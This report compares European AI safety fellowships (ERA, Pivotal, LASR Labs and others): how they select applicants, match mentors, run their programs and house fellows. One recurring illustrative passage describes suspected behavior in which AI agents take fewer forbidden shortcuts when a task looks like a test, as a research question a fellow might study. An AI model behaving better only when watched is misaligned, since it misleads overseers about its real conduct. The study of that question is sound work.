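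Pivotal asks for more in the initial application because each mentor has their own questions. In spring 2026, Häberli and colleagues expected the main form to take most people under an hour and each mentor's section 15 to 30 minutes. Shortlisted applicants then did a short video interview, a mentor-specific task and a personal interview. Opportunities for Youth (2026), a listings site, lists the video interview as taking under 10 minutes, the task one to three hours and the personal interview 30 to 45 minutes.

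LASR Labs closed applications for its winter 2027 round on September 20. The selection process included a skills assessment and an interview, with offers promised in November. A year earlier, an applicant named yeedrag took the assessment on CodeSignal, a platform for coding tests. The assessment had ten multiple-choice questions on the basics of machine learning, one algorithm problem and two programming problems on older machine-learning methods. yeedrag guessed at many of the multiple-choice questions but scored 544 out of 600 and was invited to the final interview.

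It is unclear how well a test like this identifies good researchers. MATS (2026) compared its applicants' CodeSignal scores with what happened to them later. Over three rounds, a randomly chosen applicant who got in had outscored a randomly chosen one who didn't about 70 to 78 percent of the time. But among those who got in, the scores had almost no correlation with how mentors rated their work, and MATS (2026) recommended dropping the test or giving it less weight.

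Mentors never rate the applicants a program rejects, so MATS can't tell whether the low scorers it turned away would have done badly. LASR Labs also uses a different CodeSignal test, with more machine learning, so the MATS result may not apply there. Still, LASR Labs could easily run the same comparison on its own alumni, and the MATS result is a good reason to do so.

### How many get in

CERI took 24 fellows from about 650 applications in 2022, or 3.7 percent. Two people marked each application essay without knowing who wrote it, and an interview followed. In 2023, ERA took 31 fellows from 631 applications, or 4.9 percent. Some people applied in more than one subject, so those applications came from 556 people, 5.6 percent of whom got in. Pivotal now typically accepts about 3 percent, which would mean more than 800 applications for a cohort of 25.

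CHERI is the exception, having taken 21 fellows from about 80 applications in 2022, or 26 percent. An applicant's chance of getting in was about seven times as high in Switzerland as in Cambridge because CHERI had far fewer people to choose from. Its selection process wasn't obviously lax. Applicants first submitted either a one-page project or five possible research questions. They then had an interview and answered a survey, with a small essay, that tested the quality of their reasoning.

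CHERI also chose some fellows because they were less familiar with existential risk and effective altruism. Naomi Nederlof, its director, called them potentially "high-risk/high-reward" applicants. Someone already committed to the field was more likely to get into a similar program, so a place at CHERI might change little for them. A newcomer might go back to an ordinary career, but if they stayed in the field, CHERI could reasonably take much of the credit. CHERI found most of these newcomers through Swiss university newsletters.

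This reasoning seems right to me-too programs in a crowded field, where the same strong applicants collect several offers.

 yeedrag, for example, had offers from both ERA and Astra, an American fellowship, and could accept only one. ERA considered a similar policy in 2023. It thought that preferring people without good alternatives might increase its counterfactual impact, but it decided not to ask applicants about their other plans, because the question would reward them for making those plans sound worse. CHERI's criterion is harder to game, since an applicant can't easily hide years of involvement in effective altruism.

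Information on acceptance rates is less complete for the most recent rounds. yeedrag believed that about 1 percent of ERA's applicants got offers for winter 2026. With 26 fellows in that cohort, this would mean about 2,600 applications, four times as many as in 2023. That is possible, but yeedrag had only heard the figure secondhand. LASR Labs gives no rate in its announcement.

Pivotal's rough guess in late 2025 was that acceptance rates had barely changed in two years because the number of places had grown along with interest, although applicants often feel that these programs get more competitive every year. Pivotal grew from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025. MATS became much more selective over a longer period. *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now* reports that its acceptance rate fell from 33 percent in summer 2022, when Cambridge was rejecting 96 percent of applications,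 to 4.3 percent in summer 2025. *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that MATS made 126 offers to 2,203 applicants in summer 2026, or 5.7 percent.

### What ERA learned from its 2023 round

ERA's *Hiring Retrospective* (2023) is the most detailed account of how one of these programs chose its fellows. The application form was open for 22 days, and more than half of the applications arrived in the last three. Applicants sent a CV, which ERA gave very little weight, and answered open-ended questions. Everyone got the same questions about motivation, reasoning and experience, and other questions tested knowledge of the applicant's subject.

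ERA invited 80 applicants to interviews of about half an hour. The research manager for each subject asked every interviewee the same list of questions, so that the answers would be comparable. ERA then ranked people within a subject by a weighted average, with five parts for the written application and three for the interview:

$$\text{score} = \frac{5 \times \text{application} + 3 \times \text{interview}}{8}$$

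An applicant who scored three points lower on the written application needed to score five points higher in the interview to tie. ERA followed the resulting ranking only roughly. It had planned for about 20 fellows, but found so many good applicants that it accepted 31 and let some take part remotely.

Scores in different subjects weren't comparable, so ERA divided the places between subjects by judgment. AI governance had 167 applications, technical AI safety 127, climate change 100 and nuclear weapons 51. The five climate fellows that summer were 5 percent of the climate applicants, almost exactly the overall rate. This doesn't settle the later argument about whether AI fellows had to meet a higher standard, because the AI and climate applicants may have differed in quality.

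Applicants who scored well on their written applications tended to do somewhat better in the interview too, but the interviews changed the ranking considerably. ERA took this as a reason to keep interviewing, because if the two scores had matched closely, it could have chosen from the applications alone.

A commenter objected that ERA had interviewed only the people with the best applications, which makes any correlation look weaker than it is, an effect called range restriction. For example, height matters a lot in basketball but predicts little about who is best among professionals, because nearly all of them are tall. The commenter thought ERA might not need interviews after all.

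The statistical point is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. ERA used the interviews to choose 31 of those 80 people, and the written scores left much of that choice undecided. Nobody knows whether the interviews added useful information or just noise. To find out, ERA would have to compare the written and interview scores with how well the fellows' research went, which the retrospective doesn't do.

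MATS has tested how well applications predict mentors' ratings of participants. In three of its rounds, all the information it had from applications explained 8, 34 and 26 percent of the variation in ratings. Rating only accepted applicants lowers these figures, and mentors' ratings are a rough measure. Even so, a program that accepts 5 percent of its applicants probably turns away many who would have done as well as those it accepted. Strong selection also makes it harder to tell how much of alumni's later success is due to the program.

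Among the mistakes ERA named in its own process, the largest was the length of the application form. ERA had asked people to spend at most two hours on it, but the 17 fellows who answered a survey reported an average of 6.8 hours, with a range from 1 to 20. Nine of them thought the form was slightly too long, and eight thought it was about right. Rejected applicants may have spent less time on it or judged it more harshly. At the intended two hours each, 631 applications would take about 1,260 hours in total, or 40 for every place. At 6.8 hours each, they would take nearly 4,300.

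Another mistake was having evaluators read one whole application at a time. A good first answer could make them more generous toward the second, and a strict evaluator could fail an applicant whom someone else would have passed. ERA wanted one person to mark everybody's answer to the same question instead. The form also didn't enforce the word limit, so evaluators had to invent penalties for exceeding it. And ERA hadn't said clearly how much experience it wanted. Some applicants were under 18, which made them legally difficult to hire, and ERA judged others overqualified.

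The organizers sent offers only 16 days after the deadline, but they wished they had started earlier, to leave more time for visas and to help applicants whose competing offers were about to expire.

ERA again estimates that its application form takes two hours. One applicant, yeedrag, took that long, so the estimate may have become realistic, but yeedrag found that most programs ask similar questions and reused polished answers from the MATS application.

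### Pivotal's expected-value model

With odds this low, many people wonder whether to apply at all. Pivotal published a way to work it out before its November 2025 deadline, in *Should I apply to a 3.5% acceptance rate fellowship* (2025). The model treats an application as a bet:

$$EV = P \times (F + I - C) + V - T$$

Here $P$ is the chance of acceptance. $F$ is the financial value of the fellowship, which includes a stipend of £6,000 (£8,000 for senior fellows) and about £1,500 for travel, accommodation and meals. $I$ is the intangible value, such as contacts, mentoring and the good a fellow hopes to do. $C$ is what the applicant would otherwise earn during those weeks. $V$ is the value of what an applicant learns from applying, which Pivotal sets at £10. $T$ is the hours spent applying multiplied by what an hour is worth to the applicant.

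Pivotal gives two fictional examples. An undergraduate with a 2 percent chance of getting in would otherwise earn £3,000 from part-time work, values the program's intangible benefits at £8,000, and would spend four hours on the application, valuing each hour at £20. The result is 0.02 × (7,500 + 8,000 − 3,000) − 80 + 10 = £180, so the student should apply. A professional with a 10 percent chance would give up £16,000 and values an hour at £60. The table shows how the professional's result changes with the length of the application and the type of place.

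| Applicant | Chance | F + I − C | Hours | Cost of applying | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate | 2% | £12,500 | 4 | £80 | £180 |
| Professional | 10% | £1,500 | 3 | £180 | −£20 |
| Professional | 10% | £1,500 | 2 | £120 | £40 |
| Professional, senior place | 10% | £3,500 | 3 | £180 | £180 |

The student is five times less likely to get a place, but applying is still more worthwhile for them because a place would be worth much more to someone with little income to lose. The application would be a waste of time only if the student's chance were below about 0.6 percent. Even if the student put no value on the intangibles, the result would be £20.

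The professional's net gain of £1,500 is a small difference between large numbers, one of which is a guess. If the professional valued the intangibles at £8,500 instead of £10,000, a place would have no net value, and even a very short application would hardly be worth the time. Pivotal admits that intangible value is the largest part of the calculation and very hard to estimate.

It is also easy to overestimate part of that value. Pivotal suggests that someone who thinks AI safety is the world's most pressing problem might value contributing to it at tens of thousands of "moral pounds". But the number of places is roughly fixed, so if this person doesn't get one, someone else does. Taking a place adds only the difference between the value of the applicant's work and that of the next person on the list, which may be small when a program has many strong candidates.

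The cost estimate also leaves out some of the time that applying takes. Pivotal's figure of two to four hours covers only the written application. The later stages take roughly another two to four hours for people who go through all of them. If the professional had a one-in-four chance of getting that far, those stages would add £25 to £60 to the expected cost, enough to cancel most or all of the £40 gain. Choosing mentors takes time too. In *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety* (2026), an applicant to ERA, Pivotal and several other programs calculated that spending 20 minutes on each of ten mentors takes more than three hours, before any time spent writing.

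However, a professional who is offered a place can turn it down if it isn't worth the lost salary, so the amount in brackets should never count as less than zero. This makes applying more worthwhile for people who are unsure what they will be doing in a few months.

Häberli and colleagues wrote that they learned from the model how much application time mattered, and they shortened Pivotal's form for the next round. A professional who applied to one mentor could then finish in an hour and a half, which would raise the result to £70. The longer round in January 2027 will need new figures because the professional would give up about £27,000 over 15 weeks.

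### The dispute over the model

Pivotal's post told readers that their own chance of getting in might be higher than 3.5 percent. One reader, who had felt demotivated by the low acceptance rates, argued that the post made applying look better than it was. One reason was that the reader expected the chances to be heavily skewed, with a few applicants likely to get in and most having almost no hope.

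Suppose that 1,000 people apply for 30 places, and that 100 of them have a 25 percent chance each. They will take about 25 places, leaving five for the other 900, who have just under a 0.6 percent chance each. At that rate the student's bet is worth nothing. The average chance is still 3 percent, but no applicant has that chance. Pivotal says in its post that applicants aren't random draws from the pool, and sensibly advises them to compare themselves with past fellows. But if some applicants are well above the average, most must be below it, and Pivotal mainly mentioned those above.

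The reader also questioned the model's assumption that an applicant gives up only a free afternoon. The reader was already sending as many applications as they had energy for, so applying to Pivotal would replace an application elsewhere, perhaps one with better odds. Those other applications could also lead to jobs with intangible value of their own, and to several offers at once, which the reader could compare.

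Pivotal agreed that people should subtract the intangible value of their alternative, but thought the other points mattered less. It replied that most applicants don't spend all their energy on applications, and that those who do can value their time more highly. It said that what applicants would otherwise do during the fellowship matters far more, since the fellowship takes over 100 times as many hours as the application.

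The last point is weaker than it sounds. Nine full-time weeks are about 360 hours, but an applicant with a 3 percent chance of getting in can expect to spend only 11 hours at Pivotal on average, while the three or so hours spent applying are certain. Pivotal is right that a higher hourly value can make it a better use of the time, but applicants can judge this only if they know what their other applications are worth. If they know that, it is easier to rank all the applications by expected gain per hour and start at the top. The student's application to Pivotal has an expected gain of £260 for four hours' work, or £65 an hour. A 10 percent chance at something half as valuable would gain more than twice as much for the same work.

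Applications overlap enough that applicants can reuse answers. One applicant, yeedrag, spent about 60 hours applying to seven programs, but only seven and a half of those hours on ERA and LASR Labs combined, and received an offer from one and reached the final interview at the other. Someone who has already written a long application for MATS can apply to a European program with little extra work, unless the deadlines fall on the same weekend.

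The reader's remaining objection was that rejections are demotivating, and that a long series of hopeless applications is psychologically draining. Pivotal suggested including this in the price of time as well. Someone who earns £50 an hour but enjoys applying might count an hour as £5, while an unemployed person who hates it might count it as £200. At £200 an hour, the student's four hours would cost £800 and applying would be a clear loss, so for some people who hate applying, it isn't worth the time.

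Applicants seldom learn anything from a rejection. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) compares letters from about 20 organizations, including Pivotal, and finds that many send the same letter to people who narrowly missed a place and people who were never close. In *New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026), which interviewed people about hiring across the field, seven named the lack of feedback as one of the main things to fix. ERA did better in 2023, when it gave feedback to 19 of the 23 applicants who asked for it. However, its rejection emails contained so many links to other opportunities that some went to spam, and the recipients thought ERA had never replied.

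## How a fellow gets a mentor and a research question

Fellows need a research question they can work through in a few months and a mentor who knows enough to advise on it. ERA admits fellows first and then finds them mentors. Pivotal has applicants choose mentors before it admits anyone. After the program starts, LASR Labs asks participants which of several projects they would like to join.

A software engineer who works with AI agents all day might notice that they seem to take fewer forbidden shortcuts when the instructions mention a test, and suspect that safety tests make models look better behaved than they are. To turn this suspicion into a research question, the engineer could measure the effect, look for its cause inside the model, or write about what regulators should do, but might not know which would be most useful.

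The programs accept projects like this. In summer 2026, two of the fellows ERA lists under technical safety worked on related topics. Anna Upreti studied how beliefs about oversight shape a model's behavior, and Nicholas Grabar tried to determine from a model's internal states whether it knew about a test.

### ERA: the fellow first, then the mentor

The engineer can apply to ERA without a finished proposal. After making an offer, ERA runs a short "research onboarding," in which staff ask about the new fellow's background, goals and first ideas. A research manager then works out what expertise would help most and looks for someone who has it. The engineer can suggest a mentor, and ERA says it weighs suggestions seriously, but the research manager makes the final match, and ERA tells applicants that "we don't promise a specific mentor."

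According to ERA's 2023 account of the fellowship, a fellow was supposed to propose a topic, develop it into a proposal with a research manager, and then make a workable plan with a mentor. The research manager might ask our engineer which model to test, which shortcuts to count, and what result would change anyone's mind. The engineer might then narrow the idea to whether one particular open-weight model breaks a rule less often when a task looks like a test, and how much of the difference remains when the engineer disguises the test. An engineer more interested in regulation could instead write a brief on what test results a regulator should accept, and would need a different mentor.

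So the fellow has more say over the question at ERA than at the other two programs, but the mentor still has a lot of influence. In 2023, ERA had only medium confidence that projects would suit its fellows, because mentors give most of the feedback on the research and can steer it more than ERA's staff can. A mentor who specializes in interpretability could easily turn the engineer's behavioral experiment into a project in that field. ERA hoped that matching people on personal fit would prevent the worst cases.

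The engineer also has to accept the place, and arrange ten weeks away from work, before knowing who the mentor will be. A job description for the person who runs ERA day to day includes ensuring that every fellow has an external mentor before the program starts. For the winter 2027 round, that leaves about three months after the final interviews to find one. If the two or three people who know most about tests of this kind are busy, the engineer will get a mentor whose work is further from the topic. ERA can sometimes arrange extra advisers for a project that crosses fields, which would help if the engineer wanted to run the experiment and also draw lessons for regulators.

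### Pivotal: the mentor first

Pivotal used to work in much the same order as ERA. For its summer 2025 round, it switched to a "mentor-first approach," in which it lists experienced researchers and their specific research directions, and applicants apply to one or more of these mentors.

The engineer would therefore start by reading mentor profiles to find someone who studies how models behave under testing. Requirements vary by mentor. One interpretability mentor in the summer 2026 round expected most applicants to have spent more than 40 hours on related projects, but encouraged researchers from other fields, such as neuroscience, to apply with less.

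If the search succeeds, the engineer knows before accepting an offer who the mentor is, what the mentor cares about and, from the mentor's work task, roughly what the research is like. The engineer and the mentor may still have to agree on the exact question, but it will fall within a direction the mentor has already chosen. Fellows keep ownership of their research, according to Pivotal.

The risks come earlier at Pivotal than at ERA, since there may be no mentor who works on anything close to the applicant's idea. Pivotal will still match an applicant with a mentor on request, but it described this as "no longer our main focus" and recommended that people who wanted a match also apply to ERA. Recommending a competitor is fairly unusual, and it suggests that Pivotal's staff think the two arrangements suit different people.

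Choosing a popular mentor is also a risk. Suppose two mentors have two places each, but one has 40 good applicants and the other has ten. Someone who would have been among the top five applicants to the second mentor may have little chance with the first. Häberli and colleagues tell applicants that a strong match with a mentor can often matter more than their overall background. That is encouraging for someone with an unusual CV and the right interest, but it also means that a good general record won't make up for a poor choice of mentor.

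Applying to several mentors spreads this risk but takes more work. MATS applicants also apply to mentors' individual research streams. One applicant, yeedrag, spent 13 hours on the stream forms and four on the general application. Pivotal's mentor sections are much shorter.

The engineer also has a reason to sound interested in whatever the mentor studies. Häberli and Tilman say that reading the mentor profiles helps people clarify their research interests. That is probably true of someone who has never seen a list of open problems in AI safety. But an applicant can also drop a promising idea because no mentor's profile mentions it, before anyone with experience has assessed it.

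### LASR Labs: the project after the start

LASR Labs selects applicants for ability and gives little weight to their own research ideas. It hadn't yet announced the supervisors when it opened applications for winter 2027. Applicants could look at past supervisors and topics, which included evaluation awareness, but the next list might be different.

In week 0, the first of the LASR Labs program's 13 weeks, participants study a handful of technical projects with help from the staff and try to work out how each one could reduce the risk from AI if it succeeded. At the end of the week they state their preferences, and LASR Labs sorts them into teams of three or four. The teams spend the other 12 weeks writing and submitting a paper.

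The engineer might find a project on evaluation awareness and rank it first, but others may want it too. LASR Labs had six supervisors in winter 2026. If each had taken one team of three or four, there would have been 18 to 24 participants. If half of them had preferred the same project, 9 to 12 people would have competed for three or four places. The engineer could end up on a second or third choice, with teammates who had also hoped for something else. If no project concerns tests, the engineer has to set the original idea aside until April.

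LASR Labs writes that learning to recognize a promising project "often takes many years," and it gives participants a week to choose one. They choose from a short list, so a participant who judges badly still ends up on a project that the program was prepared to support. But the team can't easily change projects in week 6. At ERA, a fellow with a failing question can talk to the mentor and switch to another. At LASR Labs, the same decision involves up to four people and their supervisor, who are all supposed to finish a paper together. However, four people are more likely than one to notice that a question is failing.

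### Where the mentors come from

The programs find their mentors at a small number of organizations. The table lists ten of these organizations and shows which programs have publicly named them, or mentors from them, and in which years. The entry for the University of Cambridge includes its research centers.

| Organization | ERA | Pivotal | LASR Labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | 2024, 2026 | 2026 | 2026 |
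| Google DeepMind | – | 2026 | 2026 |
| Apollo Research | – | 2026 | 2026 |
| FAR.AI | – | 2026 | 2026 |
| GovAI | 2024 | 2026 | – |
| University of Cambridge | 2023, 2024 | – | 2026 |
| MIT | 2024 | 2026 | – |
| Redwood Research | – | 2026 | – |
| SecureBio | – | 2026 | – |
| RAND | 2023 | – | – |

Apollo Research, in London, tests whether AI models deceive the people who use them. FAR.AI and Redwood Research are AI safety nonprofits in Berkeley, California. SecureBio is an American biosecurity nonprofit, and RAND is a large American policy research institute.

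ERA's public mentor lists stop at 2024, so a dash in its column is weak evidence that an organization has no recent ERA mentors. The 2026 entry comes from the profile of a fellow, Cath Ge-Wang, who worked with Rob Kirk and Alex Souly at UK AISI. UK AISI appears in all three columns despite this gap. LASR Labs' supervisors are the most concentrated in a few organizations. Of the nine recent supervisors it names, three work at UK AISI and three at Google DeepMind, one of whom also has a post at FAR.AI.

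Organizations from the same network propose projects for GovAI's applied track. In summer 2026 they included UK AISI, FAR.AI, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, SecureBio and the funder Coefficient Giving also supplied mentors for Pivotal's biodefense fellowship.

Some individual mentors work with more than one program. Robert Kirk of UK AISI was an ERA mentor in 2024 and a LASR Labs supervisor in winter 2026, and was working with Ge-Wang that summer. Opportunities for Youth lists Cozmin Ududec, who leads UK AISI's work on the science of evaluation, among Pivotal's summer 2026 mentors. Ududec also leads a London stream at MATS, an American program. The European programs are therefore competing with MATS for the time of mentors who work near their offices.

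The share of mentors based in the United States varies widely by program. ERA's *2024 Mentors* lists 16 people. Five were at American universities, including Robert Thomas, a retired vice admiral and former commander of the US Navy's Seventh Fleet. Two more were at METR and Constellation, both in Berkeley, which brings the number based in the United States to seven, or 44 percent. Only two had their main post at the University of Cambridge, although ERA cited its Cambridge connections that year as a reason to concentrate on AI.

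LASR Labs is at the other extreme. None of its nine supervisors has only an American employer, though two list both a British post and an American organization or divide their time between them. Pivotal seems to fall in between. Harvard FAS Career Services listed seven mentor organizations for Pivotal's early 2026 round, and four have their headquarters in the United States: MIT, SecureBio, Redwood Research and FAR.AI. An employer's address is only a rough guide to where a mentor lives. A weekly call works well enough across an ocean, but a program that assigns a team of four to one supervisor has more reason to want that supervisor nearby.

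ERA also recruits mentors more openly than the table suggests. For its summer 2025 fellowship, it invited anyone interested in mentoring to send their name, email address and research area. Only Alan Chan appears on both the 2023 and 2024 lists. ERA may look for new mentors each year to suit the projects its fellows bring, or mentors may not have wanted to do it twice.

This concentration helps fellows because UK AISI, GovAI and Google DeepMind hire people from these programs, so a fellow with a mentor there gets to know a possible employer. But it also gives a few organizations a lot of influence over which questions newcomers learn to ask. Garg collected projects and mentor streams from Pivotal, MATS and two other programs for *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, which calls fellowship projects "more like a bet than a menu." On this view, a senior researcher who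 offers a project is betting that a line of work deserves more people. Three programs that take their mentors from the same organizations will make less varied bets than three independent programs would, and if UK AISI's researchers were wrong about what matters, all three would be affected.

### What the mentor and the research manager each do

An ERA mentor talks to the fellow for an hour a week, comments on the research and suggests reading. The mentor can also introduce the fellow to collaborators, mention jobs, and advise on whether, when and where to publish. Pivotal says its mentors also give written feedback between the weekly meetings.

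An hour a week over ten weeks is ten hours, or about 2.5 percent of a fellow's working time. Some mentors offer less. MATS's *Sentinel Bio*, the profile of a London stream on AI and biology, describes the stream's mentoring as "light-touch," with half an hour of individual time a week. If our engineer's experiment breaks the day after a call, the mentor won't hear about it for six days.

A research manager provides much of the support between meetings with the mentor. At Pivotal, the research manager also meets each fellow every week and helps to narrow the project, remove obstacles and plan a career. That might mean telling the fellow to test one model instead of five, finding someone who can fix the code, or pointing out that a job application is due before the paper will be finished. ERA's research managers handle regular project management and comment on the research itself where they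 know the subject.

ERA has seven research managers for its AI fellowship: two for technical safety, two for technical governance and three for governance. With 30 to 35 fellows, each manager would look after four or five people. Two of the seven are former ERA fellows. One of the others has worked at the International Atomic Energy Agency, and another spent a decade in astrophysics. At least three people from the old mentor lists, Usman Anwar, Fazl Barez and Herbie Bradley, have also been research managers at ERA.

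Research managers are expensive. According to Safo (2026), *GovAI Research Manager (UK Fellowships) 2026*, GovAI offered up to £105,000 a year for the role. If ERA paid the same, ten weeks of a manager's time would cost about £20,000 before employer's taxes, or £4,000 to £5,000 per fellow. ERA may pay much less, but even half that amount per fellow would be large compared with a £10,000 stipend.

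Programs provide research management mainly because experienced mentors are scarce. In ERA's latest call for applications, Reuben writes that there are "only a handful of mentors and organisations" working on catastrophic AI risk. Someone who leads a team at UK AISI might agree to mentor for an hour a week, but probably not to chase a newcomer about deadlines, sort out access to computers and talk through career worries. In a review of its winter 2023–24 program, MATS lists research management among the things it provides to make it easier for senior researchers to take people on. In return, the mentors get research assistance and practice at supervising.

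That exchange is another reason to have both a mentor and a research manager. A mentor who gets research help from a fellow has some interest in keeping the project on the mentor's own problem. The research manager works for the program and can more easily tell a fellow to drop the project, publish something smaller or apply for a job elsewhere. The two may disagree, and the fellow then has to decide whether to follow the mentor, who knows the subject better, or the research manager, who knows the fellow better.

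### Who should choose the question

In 2023, ERA argued that it would have failed if it gave people only training and a place to work. It wanted fellows to develop their own ideas and discover the limits of those ideas, so that they could later build new research agendas and "lead the discourse rather than simply following it." It still promises fellows full-time work "on questions you believe are important."

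ERA's evidence for this was weak. At least 81 percent of the 2023 fellows had put learning to do research, or learning more about their subject, among their top priorities, but fellows also learn to do research when they work on somebody else's question. ERA also rated the risk that fellows would produce little useful research as moderate, partly because their topics were complex.

Pivotal argues that mentors should come first because they know things newcomers don't. Its mentors have already thought about which contributions would be most valuable, so a project can have clear limits from the start. Our engineer can't easily find out that two other groups have tried the same experiment, or that the effect disappears in newer models, but a mentor in the area could explain this in five minutes. Without that advice, a fellow could spend three weeks on a dead end, which is a third of a nine-week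 program.

LASR Labs points out that two projects can be equally well done and still differ enormously in how much they matter. It calls the choice of question a research decision, and "often the highest-leverage one." That is a reason for experienced researchers to guide the choice, and an equally good reason for fellows to practice making it. According to LASR Labs, hiring managers at AI safety organizations name research taste, largely the ability to tell good questions from bad ones, as one of the skills they most want. People who always work on assigned questions may not develop it.

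Week 0 is meant to give participants some practice comparing projects while limiting how badly they can choose. It takes up one week of 13, or 8 percent of the program. GovAI's research fellows get more freedom and use more time. According to GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track*, they spend their first two weeks exploring the field before they settle on a proposal with a supervisor, which is 17 percent of a 12-week fellowship. ERA saves some time by starting the discussion before fellows arrive.

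For technical projects by people new to the field, Pivotal and LASR Labs seem to have the better argument. Researchers develop taste by choosing questions and seeing how they turn out, but a short program has time for only one question. A fellow who picks a bad one in week 1 may not find out until week 8, when it is too late to try another. Fellows probably learn faster by working on a good question with someone who can explain why it is good. This argument may be slightly weaker for Pivotal's next round, since 15 weeks would leave time to replace a bad question.

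ERA's approach makes more sense for people who bring knowledge that the usual mentors lack. Darryl Slabe, a summer 2026 fellow who had worked in criminal prosecution and corporate law, studied when a company should be criminally liable for developing or deploying dangerous AI. Anastasia Gnatenko, who had spent ten years at Google, designed a system for reporting AI incidents in British public services. Either might have found a mentor at Pivotal with a related interest, but a program that starts with its mentors' research directions will tend to miss questions that none of them has thought of. This matters more when so many mentors come from the same few organizations.

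The programs differ less in practice than their arguments suggest. Ge-Wang's ERA project, on testing models with two researchers at UK AISI, would look quite normal at Pivotal or LASR Labs. Pivotal still matches some fellows with mentors itself, and GovAI offers both arrangements through its two tracks.

The engineer's best choice depends on which half of the idea they keep. If they want to measure how models behave under testing, it makes sense to look first for a Pivotal mentor who already does this, or to apply to LASR Labs if they would rather work in a team than control the question. If they care most about what regulators should do with unreliable tests, and know something about how companies run them in practice, ERA is the better place to find out whether that is a research question.

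## What fellows do and receive, from the first week to an extension

Once a fellow has a mentor and a rough question, how much of it they can answer depends largely on the program's schedule. ERA's eight-week fellowship in 2023 asked for an abstract by the end of week 1. The abstract had to include a theory of change, which sets out the steps by which the research would reduce a risk. The fellowship also asked for a midpoint talk in week 5. Fellows presented at a symposium and handed in their final output in week 8.

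Suppose the software engineer who suspects that AI models behave better while being tested had joined that round. A two-day introductory workshop in the first week left about three days to choose a model, choose a rule for it to break, and explain who would act differently because of the result. The engineer would then have had about three weeks to build the experiment before the midpoint talk, and about three more to fix it, rerun it and write it up. If disguising the tests had proved harder than expected, the realistic option in week 5 would have been to narrow the question.

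A team at LASR Labs has more time and a stricter goal. After choosing projects in week 0, it has 12 weeks to write and submit a paper. The members can divide the work, with one person building the disguised tests while another measures how the model behaves without them. LASR Labs also promises guidance on automating research, which could save weeks on a project that is mostly code but would help less with one that depends on interviews with officials.

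A submitted paper may still be rejected. LASR Labs counts preprints, which researchers post online without peer review, as submissions, along with workshop and conference papers. This rule makes sense for a short program because conference deadlines rarely match its dates. The NeurIPS deadline in 2024 was May 22. A similar date in 2027 would fall six weeks after LASR Labs' winter round ends, so a team aiming for that conference might finish a draft in April but have no paid time to improve it before the deadline.

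The other programs accept more kinds of work. Most Pivotal fellows write a paper or report of 10 to 20 pages, according to Häberli and Tilman, though policy briefs and blog posts also count. ERA accepts the widest range, including audits of other people's results, code with instructions and tests, and a strategy document for a new organization. It asks that the work be rigorous, clear and useful to someone making a decision. The engineer could therefore finish at ERA with a working set of tests that other researchers can run, while a LASR Labs team would also have to write a paper about the tests.

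### Talks, workshops and the other fellows

ERA held 34 talks, workshops and question sessions in the summer of 2023, about four a week. In its review of these events, ERA reported that fellows particularly valued the two-day opening workshop, which covered the history and ethics of existential risk, ways of thinking about the future, and how to do a literature review. People new to the subject got the most from it. It influenced some fellows' research questions, and others said it might have changed their projects if they hadn't already decided what to study. This is a reason to hold such a workshop before the program, perhaps online, rather than in the week when the abstract is due.

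Fellows rated what they had learned about their subjects at 8.4 out of 10, but their gain in research skills at only 7.1. Many missed training in the particular methods their projects needed. ERA had tried to provide some but thought it had been rather unsuccessful, partly because a mathematical project on AI agents and a study of treaties require such different skills. The events also helped broad projects more than narrow ones. The lack of training in methods seems hard to fix with more workshops, because a mentor who already uses the right method can probably teach it better than a speaker addressing 30 people with 30 different projects.

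The events scored 7.7, and the most common complaint was short notice. One fellow gave them 9 for quality and 2 for organization. ERA had planned to focus on skills at the start and networking near the end, but this mostly didn't happen. Many researchers were on holiday in August, and fellows wanted more time for their own work as the deadline approached. ERA still listed seven talks in week 7, one week before the final output was due, and only two in week 6, presumably because it had to take speakers when they were free.

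Many participants rated contact with other fellows as the most important part of the program. ERA encouraged it by paying for dinner when fellows met to discuss research papers, and two groups formed as a result. It also told fellows that it had no official view on existential risk and that they should feel free to challenge speakers, some of whom were critical of effective altruism. One speaker invited people to get in touch afterwards, which led to several calls that ERA thought would otherwise have been very unlikely.

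Many of the talks were remote, so letting more people listen cost almost nothing. Participants from CHERI and from XLab, the University of Chicago's program, joined some of the later sessions, and ERA found that this did not make the sessions worse. European programs could easily share more of their talks, especially since they all ask the same few experts to speak.

By 2025 ERA was doing more to help fellows network. It counted over 30 speakers and 15 workshops in eight weeks. It also held an AI policy event at Britain's House of Lords, a networking event with a technology and security policy center at RAND, and a two-day conference in London on technical AI governance. ERA's *Technical AI Governance Forum* gives the conference date as Saturday, August 16, and lists the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence as partners. The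 fellowship ended on August 24, so fellows could attend with nearly finished projects to discuss.

This was a good response to one of the main complaints of 2023. A fellow who has spent seven weeks on ways to inspect AI chips gets more from meeting people who work on the same problem than from a general careers talk. A conference one week before the deadline takes time from writing, but the ten-week program that ERA has run since summer 2026 should leave more time for both.

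### The offices in London and Cambridge

Pivotal and LASR Labs work from LISA, a shared office in London that opened in September 2023. By early 2025, LISA housed Apollo Research, the course provider BlueDot Impact, several training programs, and individual researchers affiliated with more than 50 other organizations and universities. Residents get lunch, dinner, meeting rooms, and desks they can use at any hour.

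LISA argues that ordinary shared offices suit this work badly. A researcher may want ten minutes with someone who will look for holes in a new idea about interpretability, or help installing a difficult piece of software. In an office full of AI safety researchers, someone at the next desk may be able to help. This helps a lot when a researcher's mentor calls only once a week.

The office can also lead to jobs. In LISA's *Testimonials Member Organisations*, Henry Sleight of MATS writes that participants in an early MATS extension felt more productive there and that many found collaborators. One took a job at an organization based in the building. LISA collected these testimonials about itself, so they are better evidence of how the office can help than of how often it does.

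MATS reported less flattering figures for its next extension, in spring 2024. Of the participants who signed up to work at LISA, 58 percent came regularly, 25 percent came less often, and 17 percent came rarely or never. These percentages fit a group of only 12 people. Still, some participants evidently did not need even an excellent office once they knew what they were working on.

Governance fellows may gain less from LISA than technical fellows do. A policy worker who commented on LISA's plans liked the mix of about 70 percent technical and 30 percent other researchers, but thought the share of other researchers should grow if LISA wanted to reach policymakers. LISA replied that it had no rigid split. It is a short journey from ministries and AI companies, which helps.

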